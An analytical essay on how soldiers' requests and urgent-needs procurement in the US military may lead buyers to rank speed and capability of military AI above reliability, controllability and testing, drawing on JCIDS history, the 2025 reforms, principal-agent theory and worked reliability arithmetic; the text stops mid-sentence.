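# How Users' Demands Shape Which Properties of Military AI Get Priority

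## From a soldier's request to a military requirement

Armed forces decide what to buy partly by listening to the people who will use it. Soldiers ask for equipment, commanders rank what their forces lack, and purchasing offices can track how often people use each piece of software. This information becomes a demand signal once it influences spending or engineering. Military artificial intelligence (AI), such as software that recognises objects in images, ranks possible targets or steers a drone, can reach units through the same channels as radios and armour plate. Supporters of demand-led buying hold that soldiers know best what a fight requires and that distant offices take too long. Sceptics fear that it delivers fast, powerful systems that break down, are hard to correct or come with little evidence that they work.

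An imaginary brigade flies small surveillance drones over a road network. Its analysts watch hours of video and miss vehicles, so the brigade asks for software that finds and marks vehicles in the footage. The analysts are the operators because they will use the system on operations, while other offices buy and maintain it.

Capability is what the software can do when it works, such as the share of vehicles it finds, the height from which it finds them, and the number of video feeds it handles at once. Reliability is the probability that it does what it should for a stated time under stated conditions, for example that it gets through a twelve-hour shift, in dust and at dusk, without crashing or falling below its promised detection rate. Controllability is how far people can direct, limit, correct and stop the software while it runs, for example whether an analyst can confine it to one road,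 reject an incorrect detection, or switch it off without losing the video.

Assurance is the evidence, from testing and analysis, that justifies confidence in all this. A vendor's demonstration on clear desert footage gives the brigade some assurance about deserts but almost none about a wooded valley in winter. The software may work well in the valley, but the brigade won't know until somebody tests it there. Sustainment keeps the software working afterwards. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, uses the word for a weapon system's availability and operational support. For the brigade, that means spare computers, training for new analysts, an updated model when the enemy changes vehicles, and next year's funding for all of it.

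"Speed" has two meanings in these debates. Fielding speed is the time from the request to the day the analysts have the software. Operating speed is how fast the software works once they have it, such as the time between a vehicle entering the picture and a mark appearing on it. Operating speed is part of capability, and a brigade that insists on marks within half a second may leave its analysts too little time to reject the wrong ones, which reduces controllability. Fielding speed depends on the buyer, who can save months by cutting tests, but with less assurance.

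### The deliberate route

From 2003 to 2025, the ordinary, deliberate process for setting military requirements in the United States was the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, or JCIDS. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that JCIDS determined what the forces needed, while a budgeting process allocated the money and an acquisition system managed development and purchase. JCIDS produced requirements, which are officially approved statements of what a system must do and how well.

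The brigade could not enter this route by itself. The Army had to act as its sponsor and write a series of documents. The first, a capabilities-based assessment, set out what forces had to be able to do across a mission area so that reviewers could see the gaps. An Initial Capabilities Document then described one gap and possible ways to close it, which might include software, more analysts or a different flying pattern. If the Army chose software, it wrote a Capability Development Document. According to GAO's *Weapon System Requirements* (2021), that document was to contain measures of performance that testers could check, along with quantities and dates. At this point "finds vehicles" had to be expressed as a number, and an engineer or maintenance officer could ask how often the software might fail and who would keep it running.

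The Joint Staff, which serves the country's most senior officers, sent the draft to the other services and the oversight offices for comment and worked through their replies. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which included the services' vice chiefs, decided whether to approve it. From 2018 the council concentrated on requirements that concerned more than one service, so the Army would have approved a purely Army document itself. Budgeting, development and testing followed. A purchase that got through these stages could become a programme of record, with its own continuing line in the defence budget and money for upkeep.

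### The urgent route

An urgent need is a request from forces in or near combat that officials meet outside this process. The quickest way to meet one was for the unit to buy the item itself. Early in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some units bought commercial radios and armour panels locally, according to the Defense Science Board's *Fulfillment of Urgent Operational Needs* (2009). The Board, a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, noted that commanders could use operating funds, or government credit cards for small amounts, with a low-level signature and little oversight. The imaginary brigade might pay for a software subscription in the same way.

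A need too costly or complex for that went up the chain of command in writing, and each service had its own channel. In the Army in 2005, the first general above the unit could start the process with a signature, and headquarters had replaced a 120-day limit for action with a "do it now" approach. *Rapid Validation and Resourcing of Joint Urgent Operational Needs* (2005), an instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes these procedures and also set out a channel for needs that several services shared. Requests through this joint channel had to come from a theatre commander, the senior officer responsible for operations in a region. The commander filled in a form, giving the need a priority from 1 to 3 and explaining its urgency in terms of mission failure or loss of life. The form also covered effects on safety, training and logistics, and solutions that required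 no new equipment.

A gatekeeper on the Joint Staff had 48 hours to pass the form on. One board checked whether the need was urgent and had a working group compare the options. A higher board then ranked the request against others, and a board of finance officials approved the money. Under the notional timetable, buying would start 41 days after submission.

The instruction confined this channel to equipment that was readily available or needed only minor modification. The brigade would therefore get an existing product, with whatever reliability and controls its maker had given it. The Defense Science Board defended a similar condition as a way to protect soldiers, because technology that engineers are still inventing tends to arrive late and may not do the job. Vehicle-finding software offers that protection only if someone has shown that it works on similar vehicles and terrain.

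The joint channel also had no fund of its own. It took money from other budget lines or from supplementary appropriations, which Congress voted a year at a time, and yearly funding suits a purchase better than ten years of upkeep. Special Operations Command, which had its own channel, made this limit a rule. It stopped maintaining urgently bought equipment after the operation unless someone had obtained approval for a proper capability document. Under such a rule, the brigade's software would have to go through the deliberate route or lose support.

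The urgent route is also available before fighting begins. *Urgent Capability Acquisition (UCA)*, a guide from DAU, the university that trains the Pentagon's buyers, lists both joint urgent needs, for operations under way, and joint "emergent" needs, for operations that commanders anticipate.

### Whose demand

On either route, several parties speak for "the warfighter", and they do not always want the same thing. Front-line units know the task and the conditions better than anyone, but each sees only its own part of the operation. They also tend to ask for specific products. The Defense Science Board wanted need statements to describe a gap or a mission, because a request for a particular item rules out comparison with other solutions. A brigade that asks for one company's software, for example, in effect accepts that software's failure rate without comparing it with the alternatives.

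Theatre commanders rank requests from many units, and their priorities can differ from those of the services that do the buying. For example, a senior service official said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* that the Army was buying drones rapidly, but that small ones would not help commanders in the Indo-Pacific, who have to operate across vast distances.

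Political leaders speak on users' behalf without being users themselves. In June 2007 Senators Joe Biden and Kit Bond wrote to the Secretary of Defense that "unconscionable bureaucratic delays" were holding up urgent warfighter requirements, and criticism of this kind led Congress to ask for the Defense Science Board's study. A Pentagon task force for intelligence and surveillance equipment, the category that includes the brigade's software, had a procedure that let any senior leader start an urgent requirement. Sellers also claim to speak for users. First Breakfast's *Dropping the Bomb on JCIDS*, a commentary by an executive of the software company Palantir, blamed the old system for slowing the delivery of equipment to "our warfighters". That may be true, but Palantir sells to the Pentagon and gains when the Pentagon buys faster.

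Purchase and usage data can mislead, though they seem more neutral because they record what people do. Renewed licences and hours logged would show an office whether the brigade's analysts use the software, but not whether they had an alternative, whether an officer had ordered them to use it, or whether they would have preferred a version that crashed less often and that nobody offered them. Counts of requests mislead too. Theatre commands submitted more than 7,000 urgent need statements during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the Defense Science Board found that the Army's channel had become a favourite way of getting additional equipment for changing missions. Part of that total therefore reflects plain shortage and is weak evidence of which properties soldiers want in something new.

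### The case against the old system

The urgent channels grew because the deliberate one could not keep up with roadside bombs. The Pentagon created the joint urgent procedure in 2004, a year after JCIDS, and by 2009 the Defense Science Board counted more than 20 improvised offices, task forces and funds. GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2011) found at least 31 such bodies, at a cost of at least $76.9 billion. It also traced the urgent processes back over two decades, so some predate JCIDS and cannot be a reaction to it. Over 70 percent of the more than $50 billion that went to joint urgent needs between 2005 and May 2009 paid for two programmes against improvised bombs, one of which bought armoured vehicles.

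Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, said that conventional programmes sought a 99 percent solution over years, while the wars of the day needed 75 percent solutions within months. He did not specify which quarter of the solution would be given up. It could be capability, if the brigade's software finds fewer vehicles than the ideal version would. It could also be assurance and sustainment, if the software arrives untested and without a maintenance budget, and the analysts may not notice that loss until later. The Defense Science Board saw signs of this second kind of loss, reporting that the improvised programmes learned on the job and gave little emphasis to support, training and sustainment. This is a committee's judgement, not a measurement, and it concerns the offices that answered the requests, so it does not show whether the units had asked for upkeep and failed to get it.

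Critics of JCIDS mostly complained that it was slow. Patt and Greenwalt wrote in *Required to Fail*, a report for the Hudson Institute think tank, that the system took more than 800 days to validate requirements. Jerry McGinn, a former senior acquisition official, gave the same figure in Defense News and added that JCIDS tried to define a programme's needs precisely, years ahead.

GAO's figures are lower and less consistent. It followed 12 Capability Development Documents, one of which the sponsor withdrew. None of the other eleven got through in the 103 days allowed by Joint Staff guidance. In the Joint Staff's database, the process took between 146 and 1,354 days, with a median of 287, while in the services' own records it took between 119 and 391, with a median of 174. For one document, the two sources gave 1,354 days and 143. GAO judged the database unreliable, and its own sample was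 too small to generalize from. It also timed single documents, and a programme needed more than one, so the 800 days may cover a longer process. The Joint Staff could not settle the matter because it had never measured how long its process took.

JCIDS was slow, but sponsors told GAO that they cared more about a good document than a fast approval. The more serious criticism is that it caught few mistakes. Frank Kendall, a former Secretary of the Air Force, told Breaking Defense that the people who ran it "never met a military service requirement they didn't like". First Breakfast quotes General James Cartwright, once vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, as saying that users had "gamed" the system to death, and credits Patt and Greenwalt with documenting at least ten attempts to reform it. On 20 August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered JCIDS abolished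 and set up new bodies to replace it. The service official who spoke to Breaking Defense agreed that work would now go faster but regretted losing a gate that had been "an important one for rigor". McGinn welcomed the change but still thought that the Pentagon could not function without some kind of process.

### What it would mean to undervalue reliability

The claim examined here is that buying driven by demand signals consistently gives reliability, controllability and assurance less weight than they deserve, compared with speed and capability. Showing this requires a pattern across many purchases, not one bad example. If the pattern exists, it may start with the operators who write the requests or with the institution that selects, funds and tests on their behalf. The remedy depends on which, because changing what soldiers ask for won't help if a budget office cuts the maintenance funding.

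Judging whether a property gets less priority than it deserves requires a standard, because preferring the less reliable system is sometimes right. In an invented example, a brigade can have version A of its software in two months. A finds 90 of every 100 vehicles when it runs, and it runs on seven flights in ten, so it catches 63 in 100. Version B takes a year to arrive, finds 80 and runs on nine flights in ten, so it catches 72. If 100 vehicles a month pass under the cameras and the operation lasts another 18 months, A finds 1,008 of them and B finds 432, so A is the sensible choice. If the Army keeps the software unchanged for ten years, B finds more, 7,776 to 7,434. The example leaves out false detections, upkeep and the harm that follows if someone acts on a mistake.

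One way to judge whether users undervalue a property is to ask what they would choose if they were fully informed. For analysts, that means knowing the failure rate on their own terrain, the work of checking wrong marks, and what their successors would inherit. This standard comes closest to the ordinary meaning of undervaluing. Nobody can observe such a choice directly, though surveys and experiments can approach it. The standard also counts only the operators' interests, not those of other people on the road.

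Another possible sign of error is what the institution later spends on refits, extra training, replacements and accidents. Auditors can count some of this. But the spending shows an error only if it outweighs the money and delay that more care at the start would have required, and the Defense Science Board was right that delay in such wars leads to deaths. If users abandon a system, there may be no later spending to count.

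The third yardstick is what the deliberate process achieves. It is the most practical of the three, since governments choose between the two routes, but it is relative. If Kendall is right that the deliberate route approved most things with little scrutiny, urgent purchases could match it while both gave reliability too little weight. The comparison is also uneven, because the urgent route is meant for products that already exist, while the deliberate route takes on technology that engineers have yet to develop.

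## Why users' demands might undervalue reliability and control: the theoretical arguments

Sceptics argue that even careful soldiers might undervalue reliability and control because of what soldiers and buyers can measure, how much of the record each of them sees, how long they stay in their jobs, and who gets hurt when a system fails. People who trust users more have answers to most of these points.

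### Qualities that are hard to measure

The company that sells the brigade its vehicle-finding software and the office that buys it both have limited time. They can spend it on things that show up quickly, such as the delivery date and the share of vehicles found in a demonstration, or on things that show up late, such as how the software behaves in snow. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out how rewards affect this kind of choice.

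In their model, an employer hires a worker who divides time between two tasks. The worker minds only the total hours worked, so moving an hour from one task to the other is no extra burden. The employer can measure the results of one task, with some error, and pay a bonus for them, but cannot measure the results of the other. Any bonus makes an hour on the measured task worth more to the worker, so the unmeasured task gets no time. Since the employer cannot reward the unmeasured task directly, the only way to protect it is to remove the bonus. The model assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, and a worker on a fixed wage has no reason to refuse a sensible split.

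Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a house renovation. The owner can check whether the builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder pays attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract has no bonus for finishing on time. Commercial construction contracts often do include one because, they argue, commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality. By the same logic, rewarding a software vendor for fast fielding is safe if somebody can check reliability and controls, and risky otherwise.

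This mechanism can operate even if every analyst in the brigade wants and asks for dependable software. An office whose staff get credit for meeting delivery dates, or a company that wins renewals based on hours of use, can later give that request less weight. The bias would then come from the institution rather than the analysts.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest several remedies. An employer can weaken the reward for the measurable task, restrict the worker's other activities, or put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The last remedy supports having a test office whose staff gain nothing from speed.

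The model is highly simplified, however. If work on one task makes the other easier, its equations imply a larger bonus, and this is true of some engineering work. For example, software that logs every detection helps its maker to count vehicles and to trace crashes. Reliability can also be measured, though expensively, so a buyer could try paying for it directly. *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, discussed such payments in defence contracts. The panel knew of no research on whether the payments had made developers give reliability more priority.

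### Failures too rare for one unit to see

Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake, such as marking an ambulance as a military truck, on one mission in 1,000. A unit that flies 200 missions in a twelve-month tour has about an 82 percent chance (0.999^200) of seeing no such mistake. Fifty such units would fly 10,000 missions and should expect ten mistakes in total. About 41 of them would see none and would honestly praise the software.

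A tour of 200 missions without a failure is weak evidence that a system is reliable. If the failure rate is F and missions are independent, the chance of n missions in a row without failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, n must be large enough that this chance is at most 5 percent when F is 1 in 1,000. That takes ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999, or about 3,000 missions without a failure, which is fifteen tours. At the same confidence level, the unit's 200 missions rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 67.

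In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to driverless cars. Human drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot show this level of safety by test driving alone.

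*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher's 2025 post to a mailing list, objected that engineers' precautions already give them some confidence in a car before it reaches the road, and that the useful question is how much the driving adds. The objection is fair, but it means the brigade has to rely more on design analysis and testing before fielding, which a buyer in a hurry is tempted to shorten.

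People also tend to discount outcomes they have not experienced. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa a set of gambles. Half of them read the odds. The others pressed buttons to draw sample outcomes, for as long as they liked, before choosing once for real money. Offered three points for certain or an 80 percent chance of four, 36 percent of those who had read the odds took the gamble, against 88 percent of those who had sampled. The samplers typically stopped after about 15 draws, and 78 percent of them had seen the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, reports that later research has also found systematic differences between choices based on stated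 odds and choices based on sampling. The students were playing for cents, and "rare" meant anything up to one chance in five, so the experiment is only a loose guide to how people treat a failure that happens once in 1,000 missions and kills someone.

Psychologists disagree about why people who learn from experience underweight rare events, and the remedy depends on the cause. If the only cause is that each unit sees too few cases, an office that collects failure reports from all fifty units can correct the error by sending them the totals. Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that sampling error does not fully explain the effect. If they are right, some units would still underweight the risk after seeing the totals.

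The same research also raises a concern about the deliberate process. People who read about a rare event behaved as if it were more likely than it was. Officials who write requirements work mostly from documents, so they may spend too much money or time preventing a failure that users rightly regard as unlikely.

Controls that are rarely needed can also appear unwanted. If analysts need to halt the software once in 1,000 missions, they will almost never use the stop function, and a company looking for savings could reasonably conclude from usage data that nobody wants it.

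### Short tours and the value of waiting

Units also leave before many of the consequences arrive. In *War Upon the Map*, a study of software that American military personnel wrote for themselves, Lindsay (2006) notes that personnel stay in a post for a couple of years at most and that their superiors judge them on their war-fighting speciality. Deployed users gain nothing for their current mission by spelling out long-term requirements. Yet most of a system's total cost comes later, in sustainment, which depends directly on reliability, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *State of Reliability* (2010), a memorandum from the Pentagon's testing office.

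An invented example shows how much the length of stay can matter. Two versions of a system each save six lives a month when they work. The early version is available now, but its failures cause 1.5 deaths a month, so it saves a net 4.5 lives. The better version takes another six months to build, but its failures cause only 0.1 deaths a month, so it saves a net 5.9. If the need lasts T months, the early version saves 4.5 × T lives and the better one saves 5.9 × (T − 6). Waiting therefore saves more lives only if the need lasts longer than about 25 months.

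A third choice is to field the early version now and bring it up to the better standard in month six.

| Length of the need | Early version, never repaired | Wait for the better version | Early version, repaired in month six | Chance of repair at which fielding early matches waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 54 lives | 35 | 62 | none needed |
| 24 months | 108 | 106 | 133 | none needed |
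| 36 months | 162 | 177 | 204 | 36% |
| 60 months | 270 | 319 | 346 | 64% |
| 120 months | 540 | 673 | 700 | 83% |

A unit on a twelve-month tour prefers the early version because it saves 54 lives during the tour, compared with 35 for the alternative. But if the war lasts ten years and nobody repairs the system, that choice leads to 133 more deaths than the alternative, nearly all of them after the unit has gone home and been replaced by units that had no say in the choice.

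Fielding early and then repairing beats both alternatives for every length of need in the table. A repair any time before month 25 still leaves early fielding ahead of waiting. But the repair has to happen, and the longer the need lasts, the more certain the buyer must be that it will. Support can lapse, for example under Special Operations Command's rule of dropping urgently bought equipment that has no approved capability document. Repair can also be hard for technical reasons. In work on keeping Air Force equipment running, the National Academies concluded that by the time production begins, it is too late to change reliability without prohibitive redesign costs.

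The example also assumes that the better version arrives on schedule. Each month of delay moves the break-even point more than four months later, so if the better version takes a year, waiting is worthwhile only when the need lasts longer than about 51 months. The case for fielding early is therefore stronger if the deliberate process usually runs late.

### Harm that falls on other people

Even with longer tours, a unit could still have reason to choose the early version. Suppose that only a third of the people killed by the system's failures belong to the unit, and the rest are neighbouring troops or civilians. A unit that counted only its own dead would credit the early version with 5.5 lives a month and the better one with about 5.97. It would prefer the early version whenever the system was needed for less than about 77 months, even if the unit stayed for the whole war.

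The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same problem among companies, which have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Harm from military AI can spread further than harm caused by a company. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, warns that military AI puts civilians' lives at risk and that its failures could raise tensions between states or lead to escalation. A unit cannot weigh the risk of a crisis between governments when it requests a system.

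This probably affects controllability more than reliability. Analysts lose their picture when the software crashes, but stopping to reject a doubtful mark takes them a few seconds, and the person who benefits may be a driver on the road below who never learns of it.

Impatience and harm to others are worth separating because they have different remedies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of companies racing to build advanced AI, splits the pressure for speed into discounting of the future, hazards that fall on others, and the contest itself. The same split applies to a brigade. Longer tours, or a commander who answers for the next unit's equipment, would reduce impatience. Harm to outsiders calls for rules or for someone to speak on their behalf. The contest with an enemy may be a good reason for haste.

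A unit's interests partly overlap with everyone else's. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that lower safety thresholds for military AI endanger troops as well as civilians, which gives soldiers their own reason to object. Soldiers also answer to the law of war and to their consciences, so a unit that considers only its own casualties is an extreme case.

### The case for trusting users

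Operators suffer many failures themselves, and they notice the common ones. Over 200 missions, a unit is more likely than not to meet any fault that occurs more often than about once in 290 missions. A fault that occurs once in 20 missions will happen about ten times, and the unit will notice it however capable the system is. The argument from rarity therefore applies only to uncommon faults. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also gives a reason to doubt that operators undervalue reliability, because in it a worker who owns the machine is inclined to take too much care of it rather than too little. A pilot who will die if the equipment fails is more like that owner than like an employee.

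Eric von Hippel, an economist of innovation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offers a more ambitious defence. He accepted in *Lead Users* (1986) that most people cannot judge a very novel product because they lack the relevant experience. He added in *The Sources of Innovation* (1988) that typical users of existing products are poorly placed to assess unfamiliar needs. His solution was to find lead users, who have a need before everyone else and expect to gain a great deal from a solution.

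There is strong evidence that such people innovate. *Democratizing Innovation* (von Hippel, 2005) describes a survey of people whose firms used circuit-board design software. Of the 38 lead users, 87 percent had built or modified their own software, compared with 1 percent of the 98 others. Respondents preferred a design that included the lead users' features to the best commercial product, even at twice the price. Users also developed about 80 percent of the most important innovations in scientific instruments.

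Users sometimes build protective features themselves. In the studies that von Hippel collects, 19 percent of the technically skilled webmasters surveyed had developed or modified security features for their server software. Australian libraries added backups and access controls to their catalogues, and German glider enthusiasts devised a rocket-assisted emergency ejection system. These examples suggest that users care about more than performance, but they do not show how often users put safety first. Von Hippel also cautions that people who have innovated are more likely to answer a questionnaire about innovation.

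Lindsay tested the theory in the American armed forces. FalconView, a digital mapping program, grew out of efforts by F-16 aircrew in the Air National Guard to plan their own missions. It spread through all the services for a total of about $20 million. The formal programme meant to replace it was on course to cost more than $1 billion in its first decade and had not fielded a certified operational version by early 2006. Operators therefore did not yet have an official system whose reliability they could compare with FalconView's. But Lindsay also lists security, reliability, documentation, training and maintenance among the weaknesses of user development. Formal procurement is better at supporting a system over its life.

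Berthelsen and Hartmann (2026), in *User Innovation in Military Drone Development*, found broad support for the theory in Ukraine, where soldiers have been a major source of new drone designs and uses. The soldiers' innovation depended on technical skill, workshops close to the front, and companies able to take up their ideas. Berthelsen and Hartmann relied on press and other public reports from a country at war, which they acknowledge are selective. They also warn of incompatible equipment and corruption.

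Lead-user theory is also a weaker reason for buyers to follow users' demands than its admirers sometimes assume, because it recommends listening to a few exceptional users rather than counting requests or hours of use. Those users can repair what they build, so a product that works well for them may be unreliable in a unit without an engineer. Someone still has to test it with ordinary operators.

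The users' simplest argument is that delay kills people. In the timing example, waiting for the better version loses 27 lives. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) makes a similar calculation for driverless cars. If cars 10 percent safer than the average human driver went on sale in 2020 and improved with use, they would save about 1.1 million American lives by 2070. If regulators held them back until 2040, when they were nearly perfect, they would save 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios the researchers ran.

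Their result assumes that the cars keep improving, which plays the same role as the repair in the timing example. Wide use also speeds up the improvement, an effect the timing example did not include. Similarly, the better version of a military system may never exist unless someone fields the worse one first. The researchers warned that a backlash after one bad crash could stop the industry, and an army faces a smaller version of that risk if its soldiers lose trust in a new system.

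### When the system is a learned model

The calculation so far assumes that failures occur at random. Software trained on examples, including most programs that recognise objects in images, tends to fail on inputs unlike those examples. Imagine a model that never errs over desert but errs on one mission in ten over snow. If snow accounts for 1 percent of missions, the average is still one failure in 1,000. A unit in the desert could fly for a decade without a mistake, while a brigade that moved to the mountains and flew 200 missions over snow should expect 20 failures.

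Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that average benchmark accuracy measures capability, not reliability. It is also the easiest number to advertise, which raises the problem of measurable and unmeasurable qualities again.

They add that evidence can expire. When a developer changes the model, its data or the tools connected to it, someone has to retest whatever the change affects. Fifty units flying 10,000 missions a year fly about 830 a month. If the developer updates the model monthly and every update invalidates all earlier evidence, a month without failure shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 280. The fleet would never collect the 3,000 missions without failure that it needs. Some evidence survives most updates, but engineers have to work out how much, and a unit cannot do that from its own logs.

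Copies of one model also share its blind spots. Two independent systems that each miss one vehicle in 1,000 would both miss the same one about once in a million, but when one copy of a model misses a vehicle, a second copy may miss it nearly every time. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents built on the same model often failed together, so engineers could not simply multiply the failure rates.

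Central testers can look for failures that no unit would meet by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a procedure in which a developer runs the system on independent inputs, checks each output for failure, and determines whether existing fixes would deal with any failure found. The aim is to release the system only once the chance of meeting a new type of failure is low enough. The result holds for inputs like those in the test, but an enemy has good reason to supply different ones.

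Learned software also strengthens the users' case. A company can send a corrected model to every unit far more easily than a depot can rebuild an aircraft, so the National Academies' warning about late changes applies less strongly, and fielding a model early and fixing it later becomes more plausible. Sometimes only field use will reveal which conditions are unfamiliar to the model. That favours early fielding on a small scale, with operators reporting failures to someone who collects them. But easy updating also means that an update can quickly make a working model worse.

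### What each side predicts

If the sceptics are right about rarity and harm to others, users should complain loudly about frequent faults but say little about rare ones or injuries to outsiders, which should instead come to light in accident inquiries and pooled records. If short tours are the main reason users undervalue reliability, units that stay for a whole war should press harder for dependable equipment than units that rotate. If harm to outsiders matters more, length of stay should make little difference.

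The evidence should also help distinguish a bias among operators from a bias in the institution that buys for them, though both could be present.

| Evidence | If operators undervalue reliability and control | If the institution does | If demand is a fair guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys and experiments | Operators choose speed and capability even when they know the failure rates | Operators rank reliability and control high, but purchases do not follow | Operators rank them high, and purchases follow |
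| Urgent purchases | Units seldom ask for training or upkeep | Units ask, and budgets leave it out | Money and repairs follow the equipment |
| Accident inquiries | Users were content with the system before the accident | Users or engineers gave warnings, and offices did not act | Accidents are no more common than under slower buying |
| Test records | Slower programmes, with less influence from users, are clearly more reliable | Slower programmes share the same faults | Slower programmes are no more reliable, and they arrive later |
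| AI in use | Operators choose the fastest tool and skip its checks | Contracts reward output while operators ask for better checks | Operators abandon unreliable tools, and buyers respond |

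## What current US rules and memoranda ask for

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, people give their time to whatever their superiors measure and reward. Official orders show what superiors intend to measure, and the Pentagon has issued several that bear on soldiers' requests. Between August 2025 and August 2026, the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, abolished its joint requirements process, replaced its joint urgent channel and adopted a new AI strategy. The White House also issued a memorandum on AI in national security and ordered the policy on autonomous weapons to be rewritten.

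### The order that ended the old process

The Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) ended JCIDS, the joint process for setting military requirements. Hegseth and Feinberg signed it on 20 August 2025, and the department later posted a copy stamped 7 November. Their stated reason was that the department must field new technology faster to rebuild the military and deter enemies. An executive order from President Trump had already called for a review of JCIDS with that goal. Hegseth and Feinberg also wanted to identify the joint force's top needs sooner, bring companies in earlier, and tie requirements to budgets so that money would go to the most critical problems.

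Each service now approves its own requirements. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council keeps only the approvals the law requires and focuses on an annual ranking of the operational problems that the whole force shares. A new board, led by the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the deputy secretary, recommends funding for the top-ranked problems from a reserve that begins with the 2027 budget. The reserve is meant to support useful systems between a successful trial and a place in the budget, a gap known as the "valley of death". Urgently bought equipment often needs the same help, so the reserve could improve upkeep as well as speed.

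The Joint Staff has 15 days and one round of comments to review a document that still needs joint approval. The approved documents in GAO's sample all exceeded the old limit of 103 days, so a shorter deadline may not produce shorter reviews. The single round of comments could matter more, because a maintenance office that raises a problem and gets an unsatisfactory reply has no second round to press it.

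The order names speed, integration, cost and interoperability (the ability of different services' systems to work together). It does not mention reliability, safety or training, and "sustainment" appears only in an official's title. These omissions are weak evidence of neglect, because there is little reason for an order about who approves requirements to cover failure rates, and the services can still write them into their own documents.

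Each service had to review its own requirements process with the aim of delivering faster. The review was to consider how to give purchasing officials more freedom to trade performance for speed or lower cost, and how to remove reviews and certifications of little value. A JCIDS document had needed six to eight certifications. Hegseth and Feinberg gave no test for telling a useless certification from a useful one, and they barred new layers of review that might delay fielding. The freedom to trade performance could improve reliability, since officials could drop an ambitious specification and buy a simpler, proven product, but nothing in the order encourages that choice.

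Every organisation must also pass what Hegseth and Feinberg called "a simple test" of whether it is accelerating the delivery of integrated capabilities that solve the most pressing operational problems. Organisations that fail must adapt or face reorganisation. An office whose job is to find faults before systems are fielded will have trouble passing, even when it does that job well.

The service official who regretted the loss of rigor told Breaking Defense that the joint force needed to see what the services were building and that the council had provided this view. On this account, the rigor lost was a check on whether equipment suits the theatre. The official did not mention failure rates. *Accelerating Capability Delivery through Joint Operational Problems & Portfolio Management*, a set of slides for the military health research conference MHSRS, describes the rules that took effect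 on 15 January 2026 as a change "from compliance to acceleration" and also lists risk management among the aims of the new system.

### A single urgent channel

Hegseth and Feinberg also told the Joint Staff to simplify the joint channels for urgent and emergent needs. In a manual dated 5 August 2026, the Joint Staff merged the urgent channels into a procedure called the Joint Immediate Combatant Command Requirement. Combatant commands are the headquarters of theatre commanders and a few other senior commanders, so the imaginary brigade would still need a commander far above it to take up its request for vehicle-finding software.

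The request would have to meet five entry criteria. Review would take 5 business days and then another 30, or seven weeks. The 2005 instruction allowed 41 days before buying began, so the official timetable for approval has not become shorter, although the two timetables may not end at the same step. The first units should then receive the software within a year, and fielding should be complete within two.

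Because an urgent purchase bypasses the tests of the deliberate process, the Joint Staff requires an assessment of the system's utility within six months after it is first fielded. Officials then decide whether to make the system permanent, keep it for the current operation or drop it.

An assessor can learn a good deal about common faults from six months of use, but not much about rare ones. A unit that flies 200 missions a year would fly about 100 in that time, and if none failed, it could rule out (at 95 percent confidence) only failure rates above about 1 in 34. Five such units that pooled their failure-free records could rule out rates above about 1 in 170. To learn more, an assessor would have to run the kind of tests that the urgent route skipped.

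The timing is still sensible, because in the earlier example early fielding was the better choice as long as a repair followed within about two years, and an assessment by month six leaves time for that. But the six-month deadline applies to the assessment, not the repair, and the findings help the next unit only if someone has the money and authority to act on them. If full fielding goes quickly, the software may also reach every unit before the assessment is finished.

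The new rules still give reliability some protection because a statute requires them to include a sustainment attribute, which the department cannot drop by memorandum. How much this protects machine-learning software depends on what the service measures. If it measures only availability, a program that always starts but fails to detect vehicles in snow will still get a perfect score.

The services and the secretary have been shortening other approvals too. In July 2026, the U.S. Air Force's *Interim Air Force Guidance for Requirements Process* (2026) immediately ended the service's own urgent-needs process and began a pilot of two replacements, one for immediate or imminent combat needs and one for emerging needs. The Joint Staff merged the same two kinds of need in August. The guidance left the Air Force's separate process for software needs unchanged. In November 2026, Hegseth reissued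 a memo meant to reform the long approval process for weapons that shoot down drones, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

### What the AI strategy counts

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) that aims to make the department an "AI-first" fighting force and begins seven lead projects. One pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI, another develops AI agents for battle management, and a third, GenAI.mil, gives commercial models to three million military and civilian staff. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs the department's AI work, ranks a wider group of projects by speed and impact.

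The strategy attaches consequences to several measures:

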